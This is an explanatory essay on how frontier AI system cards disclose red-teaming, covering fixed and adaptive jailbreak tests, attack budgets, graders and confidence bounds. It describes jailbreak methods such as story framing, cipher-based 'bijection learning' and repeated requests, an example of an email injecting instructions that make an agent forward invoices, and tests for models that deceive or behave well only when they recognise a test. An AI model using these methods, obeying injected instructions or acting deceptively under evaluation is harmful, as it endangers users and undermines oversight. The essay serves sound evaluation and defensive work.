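# What frontier AI system cards disclose about red-teaming, and whether it is enough

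## What is a system card, and what does red-teaming mean in one?

A system card is a public report that an AI company issues when it releases a model. It covers what the model can do, how the company tested it for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, and what safeguards are in place. Companies also call it a "model card" or "model report". *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) treats the three terms as equivalent, and for most purposes they are. The cards that attract the most attention describe frontier models, the most capable models of their day. The best-known publishers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

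Most of these cards include results from red-teaming, in which people or programs deliberately try to make a model or its safeguards fail. A company deciding whether to let a model read its email, or an official assessing whether the model could help someone build a weapon, may have little other evidence. The results are harder to interpret than they look because companies use "red-teaming" for several different activities, and because the outcome of an attack depends heavily on how hard the attacker tried.

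### From model card to system card

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), presented at a conference in January 2019, introduced the original model card, a record of one or two pages to accompany any trained model. Mitchell and colleagues were worried that models made more errors for some groups of people than for others. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, had found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face, and her later work with other researchers showed that such systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women. Buyers had no way of seeing this in advance. Machine learning models came with very little documentation, unlike electronic components, which had datasheets giving their performance under stated conditions. The proposed card would state what a model was and was not for, describe the test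 data, and break the error rates down by group. The paper included two sample cards, one for a detector of smiling faces and one for a program that scores comments for toxicity.

None of the nine sections they suggested is devoted to attacks, which is unsurprising because few people have reason to attack a smile detector. Many more have reason to attack a general-purpose model that writes code and explains chemistry, and the document changed as such models appeared. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) dates the company's use of outside red-teamers to the 2022 launch of DALL-E 2, an image generator. OpenAI then described such work in its system cards for GPT-4, GPT-4o, o1 and other models.

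The change from "model" to "system" in the name matters in practice. Ahmad and colleagues define a system as one or more models together with the software, inputs and interfaces around them, and these surroundings can matter as much as the model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a single model offered under two names. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. An attack that fails against Fable could well succeed against Mythos, so a test result applies to the configuration tested. Smaller differences also matter. In its card of 1 September 2026 for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that the model handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, the company's public chat site, where standing safety instructions precede each conversation.

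Mitchell and colleagues hoped model cards would reach developers, organisations choosing a model, policymakers, and people whom a model's errors might hurt. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) records a concern that the format suits practitioners and regulators better than the people affected. Frontier cards are long and technical, which has probably made this worse. Many people learn what is in a card from trade journalists or writers like Zvi Mowshowitz, whose newsletter goes through new cards section by section. By *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), this had become routine enough that Mowshowitz covered mainly what was new. Researchers read cards for the methods as well as the findings. Reed and colleagues argue that publication lets outside specialists find weaknesses in a test that the company missed, which is useful because companies sometimes test under severe time pressure.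 Government testing institutes may receive further details privately.

### Attackers who learn, and tests that stay still

The term "red team" comes from war games. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces it to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussian forces and red for the enemy. American Cold War simulations kept the colours, with red for the Soviet Union. In the 1980s the US National Security Agency began using red teams to test the security of classified computer systems, and the practice spread through the computer security industry before AI companies took it up.

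Suppose the manager of an office building wants to know whether a stranger could get in at night. The manager could walk round with a checklist (front door locked, alarm on, windows shut) or pay somebody to try to get in. The hired intruder finds the front door locked, but chats to the guard and learns that the cleaners arrive at ten through the loading bay. The next evening at ten, the intruder gets in by posing as a cleaner, even though the building would have passed the checklist.

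A fixed test gives every model the same prepared prompts or tasks. In an adaptive test, the attacker changes each attempt based on earlier results. An attacker testing a chatbot might look for a jailbreak, which is an input or series of inputs that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. For example, if the model refuses a request for malicious code, the attacker might try again with a story about a security class, see which part of the story leads to a refusal, and rewrite that part.

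The two kinds of test can give very different results. According to Anthropic figures reported by the cybersecurity news outlet SC Media in June 2026, Claude Fable 5's safeguards blocked every offensive hacking task when testers made no specific attempt at evasion. Anthropic then ran an automated attacker over 400 turns, letting it rewind whenever the safeguards blocked it. The attacker succeeded 5.4 per cent of the time, compared with 56.6 per cent against the older Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic added that the tasks were mostly simple and that it had seen no successful jailbreak of the production system on more complex and realistic ones, so the 5.4 per cent figure is not an estimate of real harm. Still, a reader who saw only the perfect score would have a poor idea of what a persistent attacker can achieve. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), conducted outside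 the company, similarly found that prepared disguises hardly worked any more and that adaptive attacks accounted for most of what still got through.

Fixed tests are easy to repeat, compare two models on identical questions, and show whether an old weakness has come back. But the layout of the cards makes it easy to mistake the result of a fixed test for that of an adaptive one.

### Why both appear under "robustness"

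The "Robustness" section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) begins with "static" jailbreak tests, which use a fixed set of hostile prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity. OpenAI reports the share that the model refuses. In the next tests, attackers converse with the model over several turns and adjust their strategy to its answers. The scoring is much stricter here, because the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of a given number of attempts. The section also covers tests of prompt injection.

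Grouping both kinds of test under "robustness" is reasonable, because both give evidence of how well a model holds up under hostile input. Fixed sets also often come from adaptive attacks. OpenAI built its static set from prompts that attacker models, including one called GPT-Red, had written to get past earlier GPT models. Gray Swan, a company that specialises in attacking AI systems, tested Astra on 1,810 attacks selected from its own attack arenas. Ahmad and colleagues describe a similar process in which human testers write a first batch of prompts and a program expands it into a repeatable evaluation. But a fixed set preserves attacks that worked against an earlier target, and it doesn't adapt to the model being tested.

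If a company collects prompts because they defeated its old models, those models will score badly on them almost by definition, and a new model will look better even if it just has different weaknesses. OpenAI acknowledges only the first of these effects in the Astra card, where it calls the lower refusal rates of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol "expected" for that reason. It also took the sensible precaution of drawing half of the prompts from an attacker that had played no part in Astra's training, so Astra could not simply have learned that attacker's habits. But no attacker chose those prompts by watching Astra fail, so the set is still not an attack tailored to Astra. The adaptive test later in the same section comes closer to being one.

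Headline figures need similar care. In its account of the work leading up to the release, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak evaluations, against 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The improvement may be real, but the figure covers only the requests in that set and doesn't measure how likely a determined attacker is to give up.

A card can also report adversarial testing under a heading that doesn't suggest it. In the Astra card, OpenAI puts long simulated conversations about self-harm and emotional reliance under health, not robustness. These conversations are close to an adaptive test, because an adversarial artificial user responds to whatever the model has just written.

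### Three activities that share the name

Part of the confusion about red-teaming comes from an official definition that excludes very little. The 2023 US executive order on AI, which Ahmad and colleagues quote, used the term for any structured attempt to find "flaws and vulnerabilities" in an AI system, such as harmful outputs, unforeseen behaviour and the risk of misuse. Majumdar and colleagues complain that AI companies have instead made the practice too narrow. They see red-teaming as a broad exercise in critical thinking that should begin by asking whether to build the system at all, and say companies have reduced it to a hunt for flaws in finished models. They have a point about the history. But a system card reports on a finished model, and even the narrower practice includes three activities that a reader needs to distinguish.

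In **attacks on safeguards against misuse**, the attacker is the user, who wants something the company has decided not to provide. Early in OpenAI's programme, red-teamers found that "visual synonyms", innocent words for things that look like forbidden ones, got sexual images past DALL-E's filters. The company strengthened the filters before release. Testers can target the model's own refusals or the whole set of defences, including the separate programs that screen inputs and outputs, and a result for one is weak evidence about the other. People also disagree over what counts as success. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken the model shortly after its launch, and that Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak.

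**Prompt injection against agents.** An agent is a model that acts on a user's behalf, for instance by browsing, sending messages or editing files. Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page or an email, to divert it from the user's task. For example, a user asks an agent to summarise the morning's email, one message tells it to forward the latest invoices to a stranger, and the agent obeys. The user is the victim and asked for nothing harmful, so training a model to refuse harmful requests does not solve the problem. The model has to identify whose instructions to follow. OpenAI also uses the term for "direct" attacks, in which users themselves try to override the developer's instructions, so readers should check which kind a score covers. In Anthropic's card of 30 June 2026, the heading "External Red Teaming" appears inside the section on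 prompt injection, so searching for that phrase would not lead a reader to information about weapons safeguards.

**Probing for misbehaviour that nobody asked for** may involve no attacker at all. Testers build a situation in which a model could deceive, cheat or exceed its authority, and then watch what it does. OpenAI's card describes how Apollo Research, an outside testing group, examined Astra in "six red-team environments" for strategic deception and sabotage. A model that recognises such a test may behave well for that reason alone. The other two kinds of test largely avoid this weakness, because an attacker who has extracted dangerous instructions has them whatever the model believed. Less contrived testing can also reveal unprompted misbehaviour. Ahmad and colleagues mention that red-teamers working on GPT-4o's speech features found cases in which the model unintentionally imitated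 the user's voice.

A card may therefore report extensive red-teaming and still leave one of these risks almost untested. Good results against jailbreaks are no evidence that an agent will ignore a malicious web page, and resistance to either attack doesn't show how the model behaves when it works unsupervised on a difficult task.

### What counts as adequate

An account of red-teaming is adequate if an informed reader can use it to interpret the results, compare them with other results, and judge whether they support the decision to release the model. To interpret the results, the reader needs to know what the testers attacked and what they counted as a failure. OpenAI provides part of this information in the Astra card, where it states that its jailbreak tests ran without the production safeguards and so measure a single layer of protection.

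Comparing cards is harder, even when they come from the same company. OpenAI warns that readers should generally not compare scores in its earlier cards with those in the Astra card, because policies, graders and datasets change. Reed and colleagues describe an example from a related kind of test, a set of questions about faults in virology experiments. OpenAI's card for its o3 model gave o3 and the older o1 the same score, 59 per cent, which suggests no progress. OpenAI had used a version in which each question has one correct answer. The test's makers later recommended a harder version, in which the model must find every correct answer, and on that o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35. OpenAI had named the version it used but gave readers no hint that the choice could hide a difference between the models.

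A success rate alone is not enough to judge the decision to release a model. A reader also needs to know whether the tested configuration is the one customers receive, and how much failure the company was prepared to accept.

Full replication is a stricter standard, and a card can fall well short of it and still be adequate. For someone else to repeat the test and check the number, they would need the exact prompts, the attacking program and access to the same version of the model. Few companies could offer all that, and sometimes they should not, since publishing a working jailbreak in full would let anyone use it. Mitchell and colleagues already accepted in 2018 that a card need not reveal proprietary training techniques.

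Adequate disclosure requires more than companies have tended to regard as normal. Ahmad and colleagues list what a developer "might choose to disclose" about red-teaming: which versions the testers saw and when, the areas they covered, their backgrounds, and selected examples that influenced decisions. The list omits how much effort the testers put in and what share of their attempts succeeded. Without those two facts, readers can't distinguish a model that withstood a month of skilled attack from one that somebody tried to break for an afternoon.

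## What must a reader know before a red-team result means anything?

The testers' effort and success rate are only part of what a reader needs. The meaning of a red-team result depends on eight facts about the test:

1. the exact model version and the safeguards that were active
2. the attacker's goal
3. the attacker's skill, access and instructions
4. the methods the attacker could use
5. the attack budget, meaning the attempts, conversation turns, hours, computing power or money available
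6. the grader, meaning whoever or whatever decided that an attempt had succeeded
7. the stopping rule and the full tally of results
8. what the company changed after the test

A reader needs much less context to interpret a single success than a success rate. One working jailbreak proves that the model can be jailbroken, no matter who found it or how long they took. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) accept that a lot of red-teaming aims only to produce such examples. They object to how people compare attack success rates (the share of attempts or goals on which an attack worked), because these rates often measure different things.

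### What the testers attacked, and what they were after

A model's own training might fail to stop 10 per cent of a set of attacks, while a separate filter catches 95 per cent of the resulting harmful answers. Testers who attack the bare model would then report a success rate of 10 per cent, and testers who attack the finished product would report 0.5 per cent. Both figures are right, but a reader can't work out one from the other without knowing how well the filter works against those attacks. A disguise good enough to get a request past the model may also get the answer past the filter. If the filter catches only half of the harmful answers, 5 per cent of the attacks will succeed against the finished product.

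The goal of an attack matters just as much. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed 160 supposedly harmful requests that Chu and colleagues had used in a large comparison of jailbreaks. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, they judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case, might break it in seven, and clearly would not in two. A model that answered all ten would get the worst possible score on them, even though only one answer would clearly break the policy.

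For agents, a reader must know how far an attack has to get before it counts as a success. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) planted deceptive pop-ups on copies of real websites and recorded three levels of success. In "diversion" the agent lands on the attacker's page, in "engagement" it interacts with that page, and in "compromise" it completes the harmful action, such as typing in a password or downloading a file. A test that counts clicks on the pop-up will usually give a higher attack success rate than one that counts typed-in passwords, even if the agent behaves identically in both.

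The goal in a card may also be much harder, such as finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that works across most or all harmful requests in a domain. If attackers got the model to comply with 90 out of 100 harmful requests but needed a different trick for each, the card could still truthfully report "No universal jailbreak found."

### Who attacked, and what they had to work with

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of access an attacker may have: to the model's internal workings, to only the probabilities it gives to possible outputs, or to only the finished text. Ordinary customers usually see only the finished text. A test with that level of access provides little evidence of what a thief with a copy of the model could do, and an attack that relied on the internals may be impossible for a customer. Attackers also differ in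 how much they know about the defence. Zhang and colleagues let their adaptive attacker know how each defence worked, including its prompts and decision rules.

Testers' skill is harder to determine. A tester with no training in biology may not know which question to ask and may not recognise a dangerous answer. Readers rarely get much help with this. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that access and resources were among the least reported details in 20 evaluation reports on frontier systems.

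Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* that the instructions testers receive change the results. They first reviewed 228 works, 38 on exercises with human attackers and 190 on automated methods, and identified thirteen ways the instructions vary. Some concern the text, such as its length and whether it defines harm. Others concern the exercise around it, such as the testers' expertise, incentives and time, which ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks. Testers in one exercise were told little more than to make the AI behave badly, while those in others received a detailed list of harms with criteria for each.

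They then ran a controlled simulation, using the instructions from five real exercises run by Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute. A language model rewrote each exercise's instructions for three kinds of harm (to a person's autonomy, body or mind) at three levels of detail, which gave 45 sets. For bodily harm, the vaguest version named only "physical harm", the next named loss of life, and the most specific asked for instructions for making the poison ricin. One attacking model wrote 100 prompts from each set, refined them by a fixed procedure, and used them to attack five models that anybody can download. Of the 22,500 attacks, 20,812 produced usable results, which another model graded.

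| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Risk named broadly / in some detail / very specifically | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |
| Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| With examples / without | 21.7% / 14.4% |
| With a definition of harm / without | 15.1% / 18.7% |

Some differences were larger than the averages show. Against GLM-5.2, the largest of the five targets, attacks aimed at physical harm succeeded 13.9 per cent of the time when the instructions named the risk broadly and about 5 per cent when they were more specific. Feffer and colleagues think that explicit mentions of things like ricin triggered refusals, while vaguer requests did not. For psychological harm, the most specific instructions worked best.

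The findings on type of harm and level of detail are firmer than the others, because the researchers assigned both themselves and can treat them as causes. They did not vary the examples and definitions independently. Those came with the five original templates, so some other feature of a template may explain the difference. Long instructions did slightly better than short ones in the raw figures, but the order reversed once the analysis adjusted for other features. The only consistent result for length is that medium-length instructions did worse than short or long ones. The attacker was a model, although people had written the original instructions for people. The main patterns did hold with a proprietary frontier model, both as attacker and as target.

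Feffer and colleagues conclude that a success rate without its instructions is "uninterpretable". That seems too strong for differences of a few percentage points, especially as the attack budget can have a far larger effect. They estimate that a typical change in the type of harm shifts the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, and a typical change of target model by about 1.31. Those changes would raise a 17 per cent success rate to roughly 20 and 21 per cent, respectively. But the five targets were all downloadable models, three of them from the same developer, and a wider range would probably have made the choice of model matter more.

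Feffer and colleagues' argument about coverage is more convincing. Testers mostly look for the harms named in their instructions, so an exercise can't show that other harms are absent. They recommend that companies disclose the instructions or, where the exact text would help attackers, describe them along the thirteen dimensions. A company could write that description in half a page without revealing any attacks.

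The methods available to the attacker can matter more than the instructions. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, tested "bijection learning", in which the attacker teaches a model a cipher and then asks for something harmful in that cipher. They tried 36 versions against a small open model, Mistral-7B. The average version succeeded on 16 per cent of requests and the best on 81 per cent, and for every request at least one version worked. A company could honestly report 16, 81 or 100 per cent from the same experiment. In a second experiment, with an attack that repeatedly rewrites its prompt, the best setting succeeded on 69 per cent of requests and all the settings together on 88 per cent. Some of this increase may come from trying each request more times rather than from the variety of methods.

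### What repetition does to a small number

If each attempt has the same chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that all *k* of them fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

The product with the good filter, described above, failed 0.5 per cent of the time. An attacker who tries once will almost certainly not succeed, but the chance of at least one success rises to 39 per cent after 100 tries and 92 per cent after 500. Software can easily make 500 attempts unless the company notices and closes the account.

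Now suppose that half of the attacker's goals are impossible and each attempt at the other half has a 1 per cent chance. The average success rate for a single attempt is still 0.5 per cent, but the results of persistence are very different:

| Attempts per goal | Goals broken if every goal has *p* = 0.5% | Goals broken if half have *p* = 1% and half are unbreakable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
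| 10 | 4.9% | 4.8% |
| 100 | 39% | 32% |
| 500 | 92% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 50% |

A reader who saw only the first two rows would think these models equally safe. By 500 attempts, attacks on one model succeed in nearly every case, while the success rate against the other has stopped rising. Plotting success rate against the number of attempts shows this difference, which a single rate can't show.

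Chouldechova and colleagues found something similar in a real model, Llama 2. They varied its "temperature", a setting that controls how random its replies are. Over most of the range, the success rate for a single reply stayed at about 20 per cent, but an attacker who drew 49 replies to each request got at least one success on a larger share of requests as the temperature rose. At higher settings, many requests that had almost never worked gained a small chance of success, while others became less likely to work.

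The number of replies each attack is allowed can also decide which looks strongest. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a paper in which Huang and colleagues reported 89 per cent success for their own method and 31 per cent for an established rival. Their method could draw on 392 replies to each request, while the rival got one. An attack with a 1 per cent chance of success per reply would succeed at least once in 392 replies 98 per cent of the time, so the comparison doesn't show which method is better. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) reversed a ranking by changing the rules. On one small model, an attack that rewrites the request had a 64 per cent success rate, compared with 32 per cent for one that wraps the request in layers of science fiction. When they allowed each attack at most five replies, the rewriting attack fell to 16 per cent and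 the science fiction attack rose to 66 per cent. They had also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the limit on replies may not explain the whole change.

An attacker may succeed simply by repeating a plain request. Nguyen and colleagues put 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 in plain words, and none succeeded on a single try under their strictest automated grader. When they repeated each request 100 times without changing a word, half succeeded at least once, though an informal check by hand put the figure at about 42 per cent. A sophisticated attack that gets 100 tries should have to beat that baseline before anyone credits its success to its sophistication.

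Measuring the curve directly can take many attempts, but testers can estimate much of it from fewer. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, made 100 attempts at each goal and predicted how many goals would be achieved within 1,000. Putting each goal's observed success rate into the formula above gives wrong predictions for goals with no successes so far, because it treats their chance of success as zero. A goal with a true success rate of 0.3 per cent per attempt has about a three in four chance of producing no successes in 100 attempts, but it will almost certainly be achieved within 1,000.

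Feng and colleagues instead estimated how the chance of success per attempt varied across all the goals, using a flexible curve called a Beta distribution. Under this model, the share of goals still unbroken after *N* attempts shrinks roughly in proportion to *N*^−α, where α depends on how many goals have a chance close to zero. If α is 0.4, for example, ten times as many attempts reduce the unbroken share to about 40 per cent of its earlier level. Their predictions were off by an average of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12 for the obvious method. They also found that the ranking of attacks could change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, randomly changing the letters of a request did worse than a specially trained attacking model on the first attempt, but overtook it by the fifteenth. After 1,000 attempts, the random changes had succeeded on 93 per cent of goals, compared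 with 75 per cent for the trained model.

The forecast assumes that attempts are independent, so it doesn't cover an attacker who learns from earlier attempts. It also implies that attackers will eventually achieve every goal, so it could not describe the model in the table whose attack success rate levels off at half.

### Grading, counting and stopping

The choice of grader can change the result as much as the budget can. In experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, requests translated into less common languages succeeded 96 per cent of the time when graded by a program that searched for refusal phrases, and 2.7 per cent when graded by a model that checked whether the answer was useful.

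Even with a perfect grader, the same results can give different success rates, depending on how successes are counted. Suppose a red team attempts each of ten goals 100 times and succeeds 20 times in all. The success rate per attempt is 2 per cent. The rate per goal is 20 per cent if all the successes come on the same two goals, and 100 per cent if they are spread evenly. Researchers usually count a goal as broken if any attempt works, but *The Great Pretender* (2026) considers a much stricter rule, in which every attempt must work. If each of five attempts has a 50 per cent chance of working, the usual rule gives a rate of 97 per cent and the strict one gives 3 per cent. The strict rule works for measuring how reliable an attack is, but it would be badly misleading for a dangerous recipe, which an attacker needs to obtain only once.

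When a team stops testing also affects the success rate it reports. Suppose a team stops at its first success and reports one divided by the number of attempts. If the true chance of success per attempt is 0.5 per cent, such teams will report about 2.7 per cent on average, because those that get lucky early report very high rates. A company can also make the rate look too low by leaving out some of its campaigns. If ten teams each make 100 attempts against the same model, about six will find nothing, and a system card could describe only those six without saying anything false.

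Finally, a reader needs to know what the company changed after testing and whether attackers then tried again. Companies red-team models partly to fix them, as OpenAI did when it strengthened DALL-E's filters, so the released model may differ from the one tested. If attackers find five jailbreaks and the company blocks them, rerunning those five can show that the known attacks now fail, but not whether a new attack could get round the fix. Nasr and colleagues broke several defences that relied on training a model against known attacks. Changes can also make a model less safe, for instance if the company loosens a filter because it was blocking innocent questions.

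### What "no successful attack found" supports

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended a simple rule for surgeons who reported a new type of operation with no deaths or complications. If something has not happened in *n* cases, and *n* is above 30, the upper limit of the 95 per cent confidence interval for its probability is about 3/*n*.

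The rule follows from the chance of *n* failures in a row, which is (1 − *p*)^*n* if each independent attempt has probability *p* of success. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives the largest *p* that would still produce a clean record at least one time in 20. For small *p*, the answer is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 300 independent attempts without a success, a reader can be fairly confident that the chance of success per attempt is below 1 per cent.

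Even if 300 red-team attempts all fail, the result is compatible with a 1 per cent chance of success per attempt. At that rate, an attacker who made another 300 attempts would succeed at least once about 95 per cent of the time. To be confident that an attacker with 500 attempts has less than a 10 per cent chance of succeeding, testers would need about 14,000 attempts without a success, roughly 28 times as many as the attacker makes.

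The testers would also need to direct all those attempts at the goal in question. Suppose they instead spread the 300 attempts over 100 goals, three for each, and that attempts at one goal succeed half the time while the other goals are impossible. There is a one in eight chance that all three attempts at the achievable goal would fail. The testers could then correctly report that the average chance of success was below 1 per cent, even though an attacker who wanted that one goal would succeed on about half of their attempts.

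When a medical study finds no adverse effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, how many patients they followed, and for how long. The same caution applies to red-teaming, because a grader that misses half of the successful attacks can record none when some succeeded.

All of this assumes that the chance of success stays the same from one attempt to the next, but an adaptive attacker tries to raise it. The same problem arises in fuzzing, where software engineers feed a program huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether any makes it fail. More advanced "greybox" fuzzers use the results of earlier inputs to choose later ones. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) showed that the chance of finding a given error then rises over time, so the standard estimates put the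 remaining risk much too low. An engineer who trusted them might stop testing orders of magnitude too soon.

A hypothetical example shows how large the error can be. Suppose an attacker starts with a 0.01 per cent chance of success per attempt, and that chance doubles every 50 attempts as the attacker learns what the filter reacts to. There is a 73 per cent chance that the first 300 attempts all fail, in which case the rule would put the ceiling at 1 per cent. By the 600th attempt, the actual chance is about 20 per cent. The ceiling is too low because the calculation, though done correctly, assumes that the attacker never improves.

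The bound also does not cover methods that nobody tried. However many role-play prompts fail, they provide no evidence about ciphers. When Nasr and colleagues adapted attacks to each of 12 published defences, they got past most of them more than 90 per cent of the time, although most of the defences had originally recorded attack success rates near zero. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) similarly limits its estimates of remaining risk to attackers whose resources and tools are no better than the tester's. In a system card, "no successful attack found" supports a claim about people like the testers, using similar methods for about as long, so it supports very little if the card doesn't describe who the testers were, what methods they used and how long they spent.

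### Can anyone compare adaptive tests?

An adaptive attacker sends different prompts to every model, and two attackers will take different routes against the same one. Nobody can standardise an attacker's insights, and a human team can't forget what it learned from attacking last year's model. These limits partly support the view that only fixed tests allow a fair comparison, and that there is little point in asking companies for details of adaptive ones.

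To compare red-team results, researchers have to measure the same quantity each time. This means attackers must follow the same procedure, though their prompts can vary. Chouldechova and colleagues draw a parallel with medical trials, where nobody would compare two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another, however many patients took part.

Zhang and colleagues fixed the attacker's rules in their tests of web agents. The attacker always started from the same set of deceptive pages and pursued a fixed goal on each. It knew how the defence worked but could not see its internal parameters. It could change a pop-up's wording and appearance within set limits, had up to ten rounds of feedback, and could not carry lessons from one page or defence to the next. The researchers used the agent's recorded actions and the websites' logs to determine whether an attack had succeeded.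 The attacks achieved full compromise about 92 per cent of the time on average across 21 combinations of agent and defence. These results are comparable, even though the prompts varied, because every attack followed the same rules.

Companies could standardise the same things: the goals, the attacker's access and starting material, the budget, the grader, the stopping rule and the way of counting. An automated attacker can be part of the standard, as when Anthropic ran the same one against both Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. A budget that gives each attack the same number of replies from the target does not equalise effort. Nguyen and colleagues point out that one attack may use far more computing power than another to prepare each prompt. A standard attacker will also become less effective over time, particularly if developers train their models against it.

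A standard budget can also miss weaknesses, because a defence that survives ten rounds may fall in the eleventh. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence worked at all, and they warn that their figures don't rank the defences against one another. A company that wants to show progress since its last model needs to test both models with the same attacker and budget. If it wants to know whether the new model is safe to release, it should also let its best attackers use whatever they like for as long as they can, and report that result separately.

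## What do the cards say about attempts to break the safeguards against misuse?

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card, published on 3 September 2026, contains one of the more informative jailbreak tests in any recent card. OpenAI measured how often the model withstands multi-turn attacks, and how that rate changes as attackers make more attempts. Developers also publish single refusal rates, total hours spent testing, and statements that nobody found a jailbreak of a certain kind, all of which are harder to interpret.

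Finding the results requires some knowledge of how each company organizes its cards. OpenAI put jailbreaks under "Robustness" in the Astra card and in *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October update on the models behind paid and free ChatGPT. The November card puts them under safeguards instead, within OpenAI's assessment of dangerous capabilities, according to the section numbers in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). Mowshowitz lists separate sections on cyber and on safeguards in Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section called "Adversarial Robustness".

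| Developer and model | Date | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Section 5.1, pp. 13–14 |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Sol and Luna | October 2026 | "Jailbreaks", under "Robustness" |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | November 2026 | Sections 2.2.3 and 2.2.6 |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | November 2026 | Sections 3 and 4 |
| Google, Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | Section 3.3.2, pp. 58–61 |

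Google usefully separates "coverage" from robustness. A coverage test normally measures whether the safeguards react to the requests they are supposed to catch, and a robustness test measures whether they still react when an attacker disguises those requests. Safeguards can do very well on the first and much worse on the second. Fable 5's safeguards, for example, had a perfect coverage score but did much worse against a persistent automated attacker.

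The headings also show which harms the attacks concerned. Google's robustness section has one part on cybersecurity and another on chemical and biological harm. It has no heading for harmful manipulation, although Google also assesses that as a misuse risk, over about 15 pages. A general conclusion about jailbreaks may therefore not apply to propaganda.

### Fixed sets wear out

In 2025 OpenAI's cards relied on StrongReject, an academic benchmark that combines harmful requests with known jailbreak techniques. SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI’s new safety-training method* reports that GPT-5, released in August 2025, performed about as well on it as the older o3 and GPT-4o. The new model may have been no more robust, or the test may have become too easy to show a difference.

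By December 2025 the test had become too easy. In its card for GPT-5.2, OpenAI said that it had removed the examples on which all its models, including the much older GPT-4o, were consistently safe. This makes the test better at distinguishing between models, but it changes what the score means. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 20 prompts out of 1,000, a score of 98 per cent. If every model handles 900 of those prompts safely, removing them leaves the same 20 failures among 100 prompts, and the score drops to 80 per cent even though the model hasn't changed. A reader who compared the filtered score with an older, unfiltered one could wrongly conclude that safety had declined.

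On the filtered test, GPT-5.2-instant, the faster version of the model, scored lower than GPT-5.1-instant. OpenAI investigated and attributed some of the errors to the grader. The rest looked like a real regression on requests for help with illegal activities, which OpenAI promised to investigate for future updates. OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing this, but it didn't say how many errors fell into each group, so readers can't tell whether the regression was trivial or serious.

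For Astra, OpenAI built its fixed set from prompts written by attacking models and gave each refusal rate with a 95 per cent confidence interval. The interval is welcome because it shows how much the rate might change with a different sample of similar prompts. It can't show how much the rate would change if somebody invented a new kind of attack, which is usually the bigger uncertainty.

The October update has a heading for multi-turn jailbreak tests but none for static ones. If OpenAI is moving away from fixed sets, it is giving up an easy way to check that an old weakness has not returned. But readers learn little from a test that nearly every new model passes, and the multi-turn test is harder to saturate.

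### How OpenAI's multi-turn test works

The test begins with attackers that OpenAI derived from its internal red-teaming exercises. OpenAI kept these attackers out of Astra's training and describes them as "quite different" from the ones it trained Astra against.

An attacker starts a conversation with the model and can probe what the model will discuss, changing its strategy after each answer. A grader scores the model's responses on whether they could meaningfully help somebody carry out the harmful request. A harmless response scores well even if the model didn't flatly refuse.

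OpenAI repeats this for up to *n* attempts. The model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. OpenAI calls the pass rate the "worst-case defender success rate" and plots it against *n*. The "worst case" is only the worst result among *n* attempts by these attackers, so the rate doesn't guarantee safety against better ones.

As in the previous section's comparison of two models, a pass rate that falls at first and then levels off suggests that the weaknesses are concentrated in certain goals. Both the company and anyone deciding whether to rely on the model would want to know what those goals have in common.

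A steeper curve, where the pass rate keeps dropping towards zero as the budget grows, would suggest that the model has some chance of failing on almost anything. The company would then have to rely on stopping attackers before they have made many attempts.

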